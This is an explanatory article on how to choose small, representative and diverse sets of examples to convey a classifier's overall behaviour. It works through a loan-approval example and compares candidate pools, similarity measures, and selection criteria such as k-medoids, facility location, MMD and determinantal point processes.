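# Choosing representative and diverse examples to explain how a model behaves overall

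## What a set of examples can tell about a whole model

An example-set explanation is a small set of cases, shown with a model's outputs on them, that is meant to show how the model behaves in general. Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to mark loan applications "approve" or "refuse". A reviewer has to judge whether the bank should keep using it. She has time to read only ten of the classifier's several thousand past predictions, so much of what she concludes about it will depend on which ten she reads.

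An applicant who wants to know why the bank turned him down needs a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction, for example by listing the features that drove it and their weights. Understanding how the model behaves across the whole range of inputs requires a global explanation. A correct local explanation can mislead people about the rest of the model. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a loan model that uses age, income and debt-to-income ratio. For one applicant, changing age and debt-to-income ratio might hardly ever change the decision as long as income stays the same. Across all applicants, income alone may determine very little, because the model's decisions depend on how the features combine. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the same point in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction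 with a short weighted list of features. They noted that features that matter near one case may not matter overall, and vice versa.

Most explanations by example help an applicant understand a single decision. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey, distinguishes four kinds of example: similar cases (the training examples closest to the one in question), counterfactuals (the closest cases on which the model decides differently), influential cases (training examples whose removal would change the model most) and prototypes (actual cases typical of many others). Similar cases and counterfactuals explain a single prediction, prototypes describe a whole collection, and influential cases can do either. A set of examples meant to explain a whole model therefore usually consists of prototypes or influential cases, and it should be judged by how much the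 examples convey together.

### Why cases, and why so few

The reviewer would learn little if the bank gave her the model's formula. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* cites psychological research in which people could handle only about four or five interacting variables at once, and a modern classifier may use thousands. Averaging each feature's importance over all the data gives a shorter explanation. But *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that forecast time series such as a patient's blood pressure, argues that such averages blur effects that appear only in certain contexts or during certain events.

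Ribeiro and colleagues showed how badly an accuracy figure can mislead. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of separately gathered web pages on the same two subjects, which is not far above guessing. A version trained after they had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts scored lower on the posts (88.6%) and higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. They found the cause by looking at explanations of individual predictions. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

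*Comparables XAI* (2026) reviews user studies in which explanations by example helped people work with an AI system more than explanations by attribute did, though it warns that the reasoning becomes demanding when each case has many attributes, as a house for sale does. There is some direct evidence that a few cases can convey a model's general behaviour. Eini Porat and colleagues showed 103 participants, mostly science and engineering students, six examples of a model's stock-price forecasts, then asked them to pick that model's forecast out of three on new price curves. Participants were right 77% of the time after seeing examples chosen by INSIGHTS, the method under test, and 68% of the time after seeing examples chosen by ProtoDash, an existing method for selecting prototypes. Guessing would give 33%. The model was very simple (it repeated the last price with some noise added), and no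 group did the task without examples, so the result shows that six cases can be enough but not how often they are.

Choosing a fixed number of cases to represent a large collection is an old idea in data analysis. The terms used here come from Ribeiro and colleagues, who called the number of explanations a person is willing to look at the "budget" and the task of selecting that many cases the "pick step". Earlier tools such as ModelTracker helped users pick cases themselves, but Ribeiro and colleagues used an algorithm that tries to cover the features the model relies on.

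Work in this area uses small sets of examples. Ribeiro and colleagues gave their human subjects six or ten cases, and ten is a reasonable number for the reviewer at the bank. Whether ten is enough depends on how varied the model's behaviour is. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. Its method produced thousands of distinct explanations per image, but ten or fewer were enough to cover all the images for most of the behaviours it examined. However, those explanations were combinations of concepts, and one combination can apply directly to many images. A single loan application covers others only to the extent that the reviewer generalises correctly from it.

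### Three demands and the shortcuts that fail them

For ten examples to represent thousands of cases, they should show what the model typically does with most of the candidate pool, the cases from which the examples are chosen. They should not repeat one another or be mostly outliers, which are cases unlike almost all others in the pool. *GnnXemplar* (2025), a method for explaining models that classify the nodes of a network, applies the first two requirements by choosing nodes that each lie close to many others the model gives the same label, and that lie well apart from one another. Outliers need a separate requirement because choosing them is the easiest way to get examples that lie far apart.

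If every case is scored by how typical it is, the ten highest-scoring cases will be near-duplicates. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, demonstrated this with pictures of invented creatures that change gradually from one form into another, so that each picture has a place on a line from 0 to 1. They used an image-recognition network to measure how similar the pictures were, and selected the three with the highest average similarity to all the others. Averaged over three species, the picks fell at 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55, so although each was a good example of its species, together they showed only the middle of the range.

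Other scores do no better. A popular one is influence, an estimate of how the model would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, cite earlier findings that the highest-ranking examples tend to be both redundant and outliers, which makes them neither diverse nor representative. In their own tests, common ways of selecting from an influence ranking often did worse than selecting at random. They were explaining single outputs of language models, so the result does not transfer directly to sets that describe a whole model, but it is a reason to distrust the top of a ranking. Similarly, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used one language model to describe, from examples, what a feature inside another responds to. Descriptions based only on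 the examples that activated the feature most strongly scored clearly worse than descriptions based on examples from its whole range of activity.

A reviewer worried about repetition might choose the ten applications that differ most from one another, but would then read about the strangest applicants and learn almost nothing about how the classifier treats an ordinary one. When Qiu and colleagues selected only for difference, the first two picks were the endpoints of the line, 0 and 1. When allowed three pictures, the same network added one at 0.11, close to one end, and left the middle empty. The researchers compare this to teaching the category "mammal" by showing a whale and a bat.

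People seem to avoid both errors when they choose examples themselves. Qiu and colleagues asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three pictures to teach a newcomer what a species looks like. With one pick, the most common choice was the midpoint (26.4% of trials). With two or three, people spread their choices much further apart than chance would. The rules that best matched their choices scored how well the pictures together represented the whole species, with or without a bonus for difference. Rules based only on typicality or only on difference fitted worse. The study provides evidence about what people think a good set looks like, but it did not test whether learners do better with such sets, and the pictures were not examples of a model's behaviour.

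Random selection is easy and favours no kind of case. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, recommend it for getting an initial feeling for a collection, while noting that odd cases may turn up by chance. In a set of only ten examples, leaving out important cases is a bigger problem. If one applicant in twenty is self-employed, ten random applications will include none from the self-employed about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Eini Porat and colleagues measured the same effect on artificial time series containing four types of event, such as sudden surges. Random sets of six, eight and ten examples each included one of the four types. On recordings of sleeping people's brain activity, the random sets included none. This was a hard test for random selection, because the researchers cared about the events and most stretches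 of a series contain none, but a reviewer looking for problems in a loan classifier faces much the same odds.

A more careful method can miss groups too, if it follows the bulk of the pool too closely. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that prototypes taken mostly from a majority group may tell members of a minority little about how the model treats people like them. A crude filter for unusual cases can also throw out a minority. The rule against outliers applies to an application with a mistyped income of nine billion, but not to the 250 self-employed applicants in a pool of 5,000. They resemble one another, and the classifier may well handle them consistently, so one of them should be among the ten.

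### Data, outputs and reasons

Even with a set that meets all these demands, the reviewer may not understand the classifier. Ten well-chosen applications summarise the bank's applicants, and attaching the classifier's decisions gives her some information about its outputs. To learn the reasons for those outputs, she needs to know which features of each application led to the decision.

A summary of the dataset is easily mistaken for an explanation of the model. Poché and colleagues observe that most methods for choosing prototypes don't use the model, and so give an overview of the dataset. They note that running the model on the prototypes afterwards can expose weaknesses, but the prototypes were still chosen without regard to where the model does anything interesting. Blandfort and colleagues conclude that a summary of inputs has to show how they relate to outputs, for instance by grouping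 the cases by output and summarising each group separately.

Two models can share all their training data and still behave differently, so a summary of the data cannot show how they differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in the random starting weights of the last layer. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

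Any summary of the training data would be identical for all 100 copies. Attaching outputs often fails to distinguish two copies, because on the standard test an average pair gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. At that rate, ten random questions would reveal no difference about half the time (0.931 to the tenth power is 0.49). A reviewer would see the contrast reliably only if the pool contained swapped sentences. The problem also occurs in models newer than BERT. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) describes the same gap between similar overall scores and differing individual predictions in large language models, and illustrates it with two training runs that both reach 60% accuracy while only 20% of their predictions overlap.

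Showing a model's outputs without the reasons for them can also mislead people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the subjects also saw which parts of the pictures drove the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same people answered both times, so taking a second look may explain some of the change, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

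The two errors among the ten pictures contained the clue, but fewer than half the viewers noticed it. Eini Porat and colleagues interviewed three intensive-care clinicians who had a milder form of this difficulty with a model that forecasts heart rate. The clinicians could use the example sets to describe the model's overall behavior, including its cautious forecasts of sudden changes. But they found individual forecasts hard to follow and asked to see which measurements had mattered for each one.

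## Choosing the candidate pool and the measure of similarity

Before an algorithm can pick ten loan applications for the reviewer, someone has to decide which applications it may pick from and how to measure their similarity. A typical application resembles many others in the pool, so changing the pool or the measure can change which applications are typical.

### Where the examples come from

The bank has four possible pools. One is its training data, the past applications the classifier learned from. Models often do better on these than on new cases, so examples drawn from them can make the classifier look better than it is. Held-out data, which the bank set aside during training, avoid that problem but come from the same source and share its quirks. For example, the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" did well on held-out posts but badly on web pages.

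The third pool is logged use, meaning the applications people have sent in since the bank started using the classifier. It shows what the classifier deals with now, but it may contain few of the kinds of cases that worry the reviewer. The fourth pool, generated inputs, can fill such gaps, though these inputs may differ from real cases in unintended ways. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used generated texts to test features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model that respond to particular kinds of text. Eight features had descriptions that scored over 0.9 on a standard test, yet had a sensitivity score of zero on new texts written to activate them. For three of the eight, the zero score may be due to the generated texts, which began with the words meant to activate the feature.

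The wrong pool will miss some behaviour entirely. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* examines about 131,000 features per layer in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. On a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, an average of 15% of the features never activated, so the sample would have provided no examples for them. On a collection closer to the training data, only 1% never activated.

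The bank also has to decide how much weight to give each application. If all applications count equally, the 250 self-employed applicants in the pool of 5,000 would account for only half an example in a proportional set of ten. If they ask for loans four times as large as other applicants do on average, and the bank weights each application by loan size, their share rises from 5% to 17% (1,000 out of 5,750), or nearly two examples in ten. Weighting by loan size makes sense when the reviewer is looking for expensive mistakes, but she needs to know about it, or she will think self-employed applicants are more common than they are.

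The bank faces a similar choice with the classifier's decisions. If the classifier approves 90% of applicants, a set of ten examples that mirrors a single pool will contain nine approvals and one refusal. The bank can instead pool approvals and refusals separately and take five examples from each, which gives the reviewer more refusals to study but hides how rare they are. *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Hooker and Wells, 2016) chooses examples class by class in this way. To explain the classifier, the bank should split the pool by the classifier's decisions, even the wrong ones, so an applicant refused by mistake belongs with the refusals.

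### The same neuron in four datasets

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an explanation can depend on the candidate pool. Each neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, produces a number, its activation, for each input. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers commonly read the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. The study applied this method to neurons in the last layer, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets.

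The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels showed people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggests a clear account of what the neuron responds to, but the three accounts have nothing obvious in common.

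Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons, and both annotators found a pattern for 27 of the 33 tested (82%). A random mixture is unlikely to stand for a concept, so a clear theme in the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron stands for one.

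Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and have something in common. Outliers also contributed, with the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences accounting for 48% of that dataset's top activations, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they found one.

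The study covers one old model and a few dozen neurons, but later work supports its advice to test an interpretation on several datasets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated a standard test on two newer models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. In this test, one language model describes a feature from examples and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The paper scored the same features on four collections of text: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code. For Pythia, the average score for telling activating texts from others varied only from 0.655 to 0.688, but the scores of individual features varied widely. The Pile and C4 are both general collections dominated by web text, yet on one of the paper's four measures, the ten best-described features in each overlapped less than chance would predict.

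A difference between two pools may be partly due to luck in sampling rather than to the collections themselves. When van der Ben and colleagues kept the collection fixed and only drew new examples from it, the overlap between the top ten features was still near or below chance on three of the four measures. The reviewer can check for this easily by having the bank draw its pool of applications several times and seeing whether the chosen examples support the same conclusions about the model each time.

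### Sampling beyond the strongest activations

Looking only at top activations limits the pool to one extreme. If the bank did the same with its classifier, the reviewer would read only the ten applications with the highest refusal scores and learn nothing about borderline ones.

Recent work on language models often samples more widely. A baseline method in *Circuit Insights* (2025) picks 15 texts at random from the 1,000 strongest, which broadens the selection only slightly. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) draws 16 from anywhere above the median activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects up to ten of the strongest texts plus five from each quarter of the non-zero range. It then tests the description on inactive texts as well, including harder ones that activate a similar feature. *Building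 Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples the most widely of these, covering every band of activation as well as documents on which the feature is inactive. It tests each description by having a language model use it to predict which band each of 50 documents came from, so a description that fits only the strongest cases should do badly.

Sampling more widely has drawbacks. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gave a language model 40 short excerpts per feature. Descriptions based on randomly sampled excerpts covered more cases than those based on the strongest excerpts, but sometimes fitted the strongest cases less well. Taking excerpts evenly from ten bands of activation could produce descriptions too broad to mean anything. This may be partly because weak activations are often harder to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability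 without explanations* (2025) found that for most features, accuracy on its interpretability test fell from the strongest examples to the weakest.

Another response is to sort the activating texts into groups and describe each group separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. The method works in three steps:

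1. It takes 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of a neuron's activations.
2. A general text-embedding model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the lists into five groups.
3. A language model describes each group from its 20 strongest excerpts.

To score a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fitted it, then measured how often these activated the neuron more than random texts did (0.5 is chance). For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives one description per neuron.

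That comparison favours PRISM because it had five attempts. Its five descriptions averaged 0.65, and the best of five descriptions made from random sentences scored 0.68. For features in two other models, PRISM's best description did no better than a competing method's single one. On GPT-2 XL, sampling from the top quarter of the activation range gave 0.85, the middle two quarters 0.74 each and the bottom quarter 0.69, about the same as random sentences. However, the score rewards descriptions of texts that activate the neuron strongly, so it was likely to favour the top of the range.

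*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups descriptions instead of texts. A language model lists every pattern it can find in the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits the list into single conditions. The method then merges conditions that mean nearly the same thing. This gave about 5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2 to 2.5 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Repeatedly rewriting each description to better predict the activations raised its score by about 0.05 to 0.10.

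Both methods start from the strongest texts, so they separate different kinds of strong cases but don't add weaker ones. The reviewer needs examples that vary in both strength and kind. The bank could sample applications across the whole range of refusal scores, then group the refusals to see whether they fall into distinct kinds. To group them, it needs a way to measure similarity.

### Distance, kernels and width

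The simplest measure compares the data in two applications directly. Euclidean distance, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. This distance depends on the units. If income is in pounds and debt is a percentage of income, a gap of £1,000 counts for far more than a gap of 20 percentage points, so analysts usually divide each feature by its typical spread first. Categories such as occupation need a separate rule.

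Many selection methods turn distance into similarity with a kernel, a function that gives each pair of cases a similarity score. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two cases. The score is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width, σ, sets how quickly it falls. Take four applicants with incomes of £30,000, £32,000, £40,000 and £70,000, and compare the first with the other three:

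| Compared with £30,000 | Width £2,000 | Width £10,000 | Width £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £32,000 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| £40,000 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| £70,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

At the narrowest width, the first applicant has one neighbour. At the middle width she has two, and at the widest even the applicant on £70,000 counts as fairly similar to her. The width also changes which applicant is most typical, measured by adding up each one's similarity to the other three. The applicant on £32,000 is the most typical at the middle width, and the one on £40,000 is at the widest. The applicant on £70,000 is an outlier at the middle width, but only somewhat less typical than the others at the widest.

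Almost every case looks unique if the width is too narrow, while too wide a width makes all cases look alike and hides small groups within the majority. A common default is the median distance between pairs of cases, which here is £20,000 and makes £40,000 the most typical income. Nothing guarantees that this default is right, so it is worth trying a few widths and checking whether the chosen examples change.

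### Three refused applicants

Similar data do not guarantee similar reasons. Suppose the bank's classifier refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income and anyone with less than 12 months in their current job, and approves everyone else. It refuses all three of these applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Debt payments | Time in job | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £40,000 | 41% | 13 months | Debt |
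| Ben | £40,000 | 39% | 11 months | Time in job |
| Clara | £150,000 | 55% | 20 years | Debt |

Distance measured on the **raw data** pairs Ana with Ben. If the typical spread is £30,000 for income, 12 points for debt and 60 months for time in job, Ana is 0.17 from Ben and 5.4 from Clara. Raw distance is useful for describing who applies. But it does not use the classifier, so Ana and Ben count as similar even though they fall on opposite sides of both of the classifier's thresholds.

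**A general embedding.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for an input, with similar lists for inputs the network treats as similar. A general embedding comes from a network trained on broad data for other purposes. It suits text and images, where comparing individual letters or pixels is a poor measure of similarity. Ana's and Ben's applications read almost identically, so it would probably pair them too. But it can miss what is specific to the model under study. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, a general image embedding might well have grouped the pictures by animal, while the classifier sorted them by snow.

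If the classifier is a neural network, the bank can compare cases using the model's hidden layers, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. *GnnXemplar* does this for large graphs of linked nodes, where the same pattern of links and attributes rarely repeats exactly. Which cases count as similar depends on the layer. Ana and Ben may be paired in an early layer, which may keep most of the original data, while all three may be grouped together in a late layer, which may keep little beyond "refuse".

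*Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Lam, Chu and colleagues, uses a hidden layer in a way that stays closer to the model's reasons. Because a model may not classify similar-looking images by the same logic, the method looks for a region, bounded by pieces of the model's decision boundary, that holds as many images of one predicted class as possible and few or none of any other. Under the loan rule, the region "debt above 40%" contains Ana and Clara but not Ben.

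**Shared leaves in a tree ensemble.** A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests until the case reaches an end point, called a leaf, which gives the prediction. A random forest combines many such trees. Tan and colleagues measure the similarity of two cases as the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. Suppose the bank uses 100 trees that test debt first and then, if debt is low enough, time in job. The debt limit is 40% in 80 trees and 38% in the other 20. Ana and Clara share a leaf in all 100 trees, so their similarity is 1. Ana and Ben share a leaf only in the 20 trees with the 38% limit, so their similarity is 0.2.

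This measure handles categories, and rescaling a feature does not affect it. It also gives less weight to features that the trees rarely use. But it can separate cases that the model refuses for the same reason. For example, if every tree first split on whether income exceeded £100,000, Ana and Clara would never share a leaf, even if both branches then used the same debt limit.

The early evidence for tree-leaf distance was mixed. Tan and colleagues ran an existing selection method with both Euclidean and tree-leaf distance and tested how well the selected prototypes classified new cases. On a small dataset of iris flowers, tree-leaf distance raised accuracy from 83% to 97%, but the method selected 26 prototypes instead of 8. On a dataset of glass samples, accuracy rose from 67% to 70%, while the number of prototypes rose from 27 to 119, out of 128 training cases. The extra prototypes may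 explain much of the gain, and a set that large would be useless to a reviewer who only has time to look at ten.

**Feature importance.** The bank can compare the feature weights in the applicants' local explanations instead of their data. Debt would have the largest weight for Ana and Clara, and time in job would for Ben, so this measure pairs Ana with Clara. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) uses such a comparison to find the features that matter both for a case and for its nearest prototype. The measure is only as good as the method that produces the weights. If the measure ignores the weights' signs, it can also pair someone refused because of high debt with someone approved because of low debt.

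**Loss gradients.** Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the recorded answers. The gradient for one case shows how its loss would change with a small change to each parameter. Two cases are alike if an adjustment that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other. In a neural network that detects high debt and short employment separately, this measure would tend to pair Ana with Clara, provided their recorded answers agree. If Ana's recorded answer is approval and Clara's is refusal, their gradients may point in opposite directions. The measure also needs a recorded answer for every case, which logged applications often lack, and it is not very informative for cases the model already fits almost perfectly, because their gradients are close to zero.

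### Matching the pool and measure to the purpose

The best measure depends on the reviewer's purpose. A reviewer checking whether the bank treats similar people alike should see Ana and Ben side by side, while one trying to learn why it refuses people should see Ana and Clara. Whichever measure the bank chooses, it should tell the reviewer where the pool came from, how large it is and how the examples were sampled, much as van der Ben and colleagues recommend for tests of feature descriptions. The table lists suggested starting points.

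| Purpose | Pool | Measure of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| See how the model handles everyday cases | Logged use, each case counted once | Scaled raw data; a general embedding for text or images |
| Learn the reasons for its decisions | Held-out or logged cases, split by predicted class | Shared leaves for tree ensembles; otherwise feature importance |
| Find costly mistakes | Logged use weighted by stakes, with generated cases for rare situations | Feature importance or a hidden layer |
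| Check whether similar people get similar decisions | Logged use, with all decisions in one pool | Scaled raw data |
| Check whether an explanation holds elsewhere | A second pool from a different source | The same measure as for the first pool |
| Trace behaviour back to training | Training data | Loss gradients |

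## Choosing the criterion: representative, diverse or both

With a pool and a measure of similarity in place, the bank needs a criterion, a formula that scores each possible set of examples. An algorithm then searches for the set with the best score. The common criteria often disagree about which set that is, and six points on a line are enough to show why:

0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 30

Each point represents a loan application, and similar applications lie close together. The points 0, 1 and 2 form the largest group, 10 and 11 form a smaller one, and 30 is an outlier. The reviewer has time for two examples. For criteria that use similarity instead of distance, similarity is max(0, 1 − distance/5), which is 1 for identical points, 0.8 for points one apart and 0 for points at least five apart.

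Scoring the points one at a time fails on this pool. Density ranking adds up each point's similarity to every point in the pool, including itself, and picks the points with the highest totals. Point 1 gets 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.6, points 0 and 2 get 2.4 each, 10 and 11 get 1.8 each, and 30 gets 1. The two examples are therefore point 1 and either 0 or 2. They show nearly the same thing, and the reviewer sees nothing from the other half of the pool.

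The remaining criteria score the set as a whole. In their formulas, v and w stand for any cases in the pool, a and b for chosen examples, d for distance and s for similarity.

### Distance from the pool to the examples

The k-medoids criterion looks for the set with the smallest value of

Σᵥ minₐ d(v, a)

It adds up each case's distance to its nearest example. For {2, 30} the sum is 2 + 1 + 0 + 8 + 9 + 0 = 20, the lowest of any pair. For {1, 11} it is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 19 = 22.

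The k-centre criterion replaces the sum with a maximum:

maxᵥ minₐ d(v, a)

It minimises the largest distance between any case and its nearest example. This again favours {2, 30}, where the largest distance is 9, between 11 and 2. With {1, 11}, it would be 19, between the outlier, 30, and 11.

Under both criteria, one of the two examples is therefore the odd application at 30, and the reviewer sees nothing from the group at 10 and 11. Leaving 30 without a nearby example worsens the score more than a good fit for the other five points improves it.

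### Distance between the examples

Total pairwise distance is a pure measure of diversity. It looks for the set with the largest value of

Σ d(a, b), counting each pair once

The highest-scoring pair is {0, 30}, with a score of 30. The rest of the pool has no effect on the score, so adding a thousand applications between 0 and 30 would not change the choice.

With three examples, this criterion has another fault. The set {0, 11, 30} scores 11 + 19 + 30 = 60, and so does {0, 1, 30}, with 1 + 29 + 30. Including the near-duplicate does not lower the total because its large distance from 30 makes up for its small distance from 0. *GIST* (2024), a method for selecting diverse and useful data, avoids this by scoring diversity as the smallest distance between any two examples, which is 11 for the first set and 1 for the second. With only two examples, both criteria give the same score, so the smallest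 distance also selects {0, 30}.

Selecting for diversity also favours outlying examples in larger pools. In *DisC Diversity*, Drosou and Pitoura (2012) selected 15 points from a clustered two-dimensional dataset. Maximising the total distance between points favoured the outskirts, while maximising the smallest distance spread the points better but missed the dense centres of the clusters. Similarly, the five most different photographs in an example from *Vis-DSS* (2018), a toolkit for summarising images and video, include one in which a hand covers the camera.

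Selecting for diversity can pick the wrong points even when the pool has no outliers. In a small example from *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020), the best cluster centres are points 2 and 5, but the two points furthest apart are 1 and 6. The most distant points lie at the ends rather than inside the groups, where good centres are found.

### Similarity with a floor

Facility location, named after the problem of placing warehouses near customers, looks for the set with the largest value of

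Σᵥ maxₐ s(v, a)

The score is the sum of each case's similarity to its closest chosen example. The pair {1, 10} scores 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 4.4, and {1, 11} ties with it. The pair {1, 30} scores 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3.6. Choosing 30 as the second example adds 1 to the score, all of it from 30 itself, whereas choosing 10 adds 1.8.

Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that facility location is similar to k-medoids. The difference here is that similarity cannot fall below 0. An application contributes 0 whether it is five or five hundred away from its nearest example, so an outlier can lower the set's score by at most one point. Bilmes illustrates the criterion by choosing ten of 1,000 points in a plane. The chosen points cover the plane well, while three random sets of ten leave large regions empty or include close neighbours.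 On the photographs in *Vis-DSS*, facility location selects one image from each cluster and no outliers.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the examples, taken as a small sample, differ in distribution from the pool. With n cases in the pool and k examples, its square is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ s(v, w) − (2/nk) Σ s(v, a) + (1/k²) Σ s(a, b)

The sums run over all ordered pairs, including each case paired with itself. The first term is the average similarity within the pool, which is the same for every set. Jitkrittum (2017), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, calls the other two terms relevancy and redundancy. A set scores well if its examples resemble the pool but not one another. Jitkrittum's slides present MMD-critic, a method by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo that uses this score to choose typical cases and then adds exceptions.

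For the six points, the first term is 12/36 = 0.333. For {1, 10}, the relevancy term is (2/12) × 4.4 = 0.733 and the redundancy term is (1/4) × 2 = 0.5, so MMD² is 0.333 − 0.733 + 0.5 = 0.10. For {1, 30}, MMD² is 0.333 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.23. The best pairs are again {1, 10} and {1, 11}. The pair {1, 2} has higher relevancy (0.833), but its redundancy is also higher (0.9), so its MMD² is 0.40.

Facility location and MMD differ once the reviewer can see three examples. Facility location scores {1, 10, 30}, which has an example from every group, at 5.4 and {0, 2, 10} at 4.6. Under MMD the two sets tie. Half the pool lies between 0 and 2, so including a second example from that group matches the pool's proportions as well as including the outlier, 30, does. Facility location therefore suits a reviewer who wants to see each common kind of case, and MMD suits one who also wants the examples to reflect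 how common each kind is.

### The determinant

The log-determinant measures diversity through similarity. The algorithm puts the similarities among the chosen examples in a square table, or matrix, and looks for the set with the largest

log det(s(a, b))

For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical examples and 1 for examples with no similarity. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, picture each example as an arrow, so the determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span. Two arrows pointing in almost the same direction span very little area.

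A determinantal point process (DPP) uses this to select sets at random, each with probability proportional to its determinant. The idea comes from quantum physics, where it describes particles that are unlikely to be found close together. A DPP can make similar items less likely to appear together, but not more likely. Users can draw a random set or search for the most probable one. When Kulesza and Taskar used DPPs to select sentences for news summaries, searching gave better results than drawing at random.

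On the six points, the log-determinant rejects near-duplicates such as {1, 2}, which has a determinant of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. But every pair from two different groups, including {1, 10} and {1, 30}, has a determinant of 1, so 11 of the 15 possible pairs tie for the highest value. The criterion does not depend on how many cases each example represents.

A similarity that stays above zero at longer distances would break the tie in favour of the outlier. If similarity were 1 − distance/50, the determinant would be 0.33 for {1, 10} and 0.84 for {0, 30}, the highest of any pair.

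The table compares the main pairs. Lower is better in the columns for k-medoids, k-centre and MMD², and higher is better in the others.

| Pair | k-medoids | k-centre | Pairwise distance | Facility location | MMD² | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 46 | 28 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| {0, 30} | 24 | 11 | **30** | 3.4 | 0.27 | **1** |
| {2, 30} | **20** | **9** | 28 | 3.4 | 0.27 | **1** |
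| {1, 30} | 21 | 10 | 29 | 3.6 | 0.23 | **1** |
| {1, 10} | 23 | 20 | 9 | **4.4** | **0.10** | **1** |
| {1, 11} | 22 | 19 | 10 | **4.4** | **0.10** | **1** |

### Adding a quality score

The bank often has a reason to prefer some applications regardless of which others are in the set. It might score each one by how typical it is, how much money is at stake or how strongly it influenced the classifier. The algorithm has to combine this quality score, q, with diversity, or it will just pick the highest-scoring applications.

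One way is a weighted sum, as Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, use for choosing influential training examples:

Σ q(a) + γ R(S)

R(S) scores the whole set S, and γ sets the weight of that score. At γ = 0, the formula reduces to a ranking by quality. Bhatt and colleagues offer three choices for R: a penalty for similarity between the examples, facility location and MMD. The penalty only makes the examples differ from one another, while the other two also make them represent the data.

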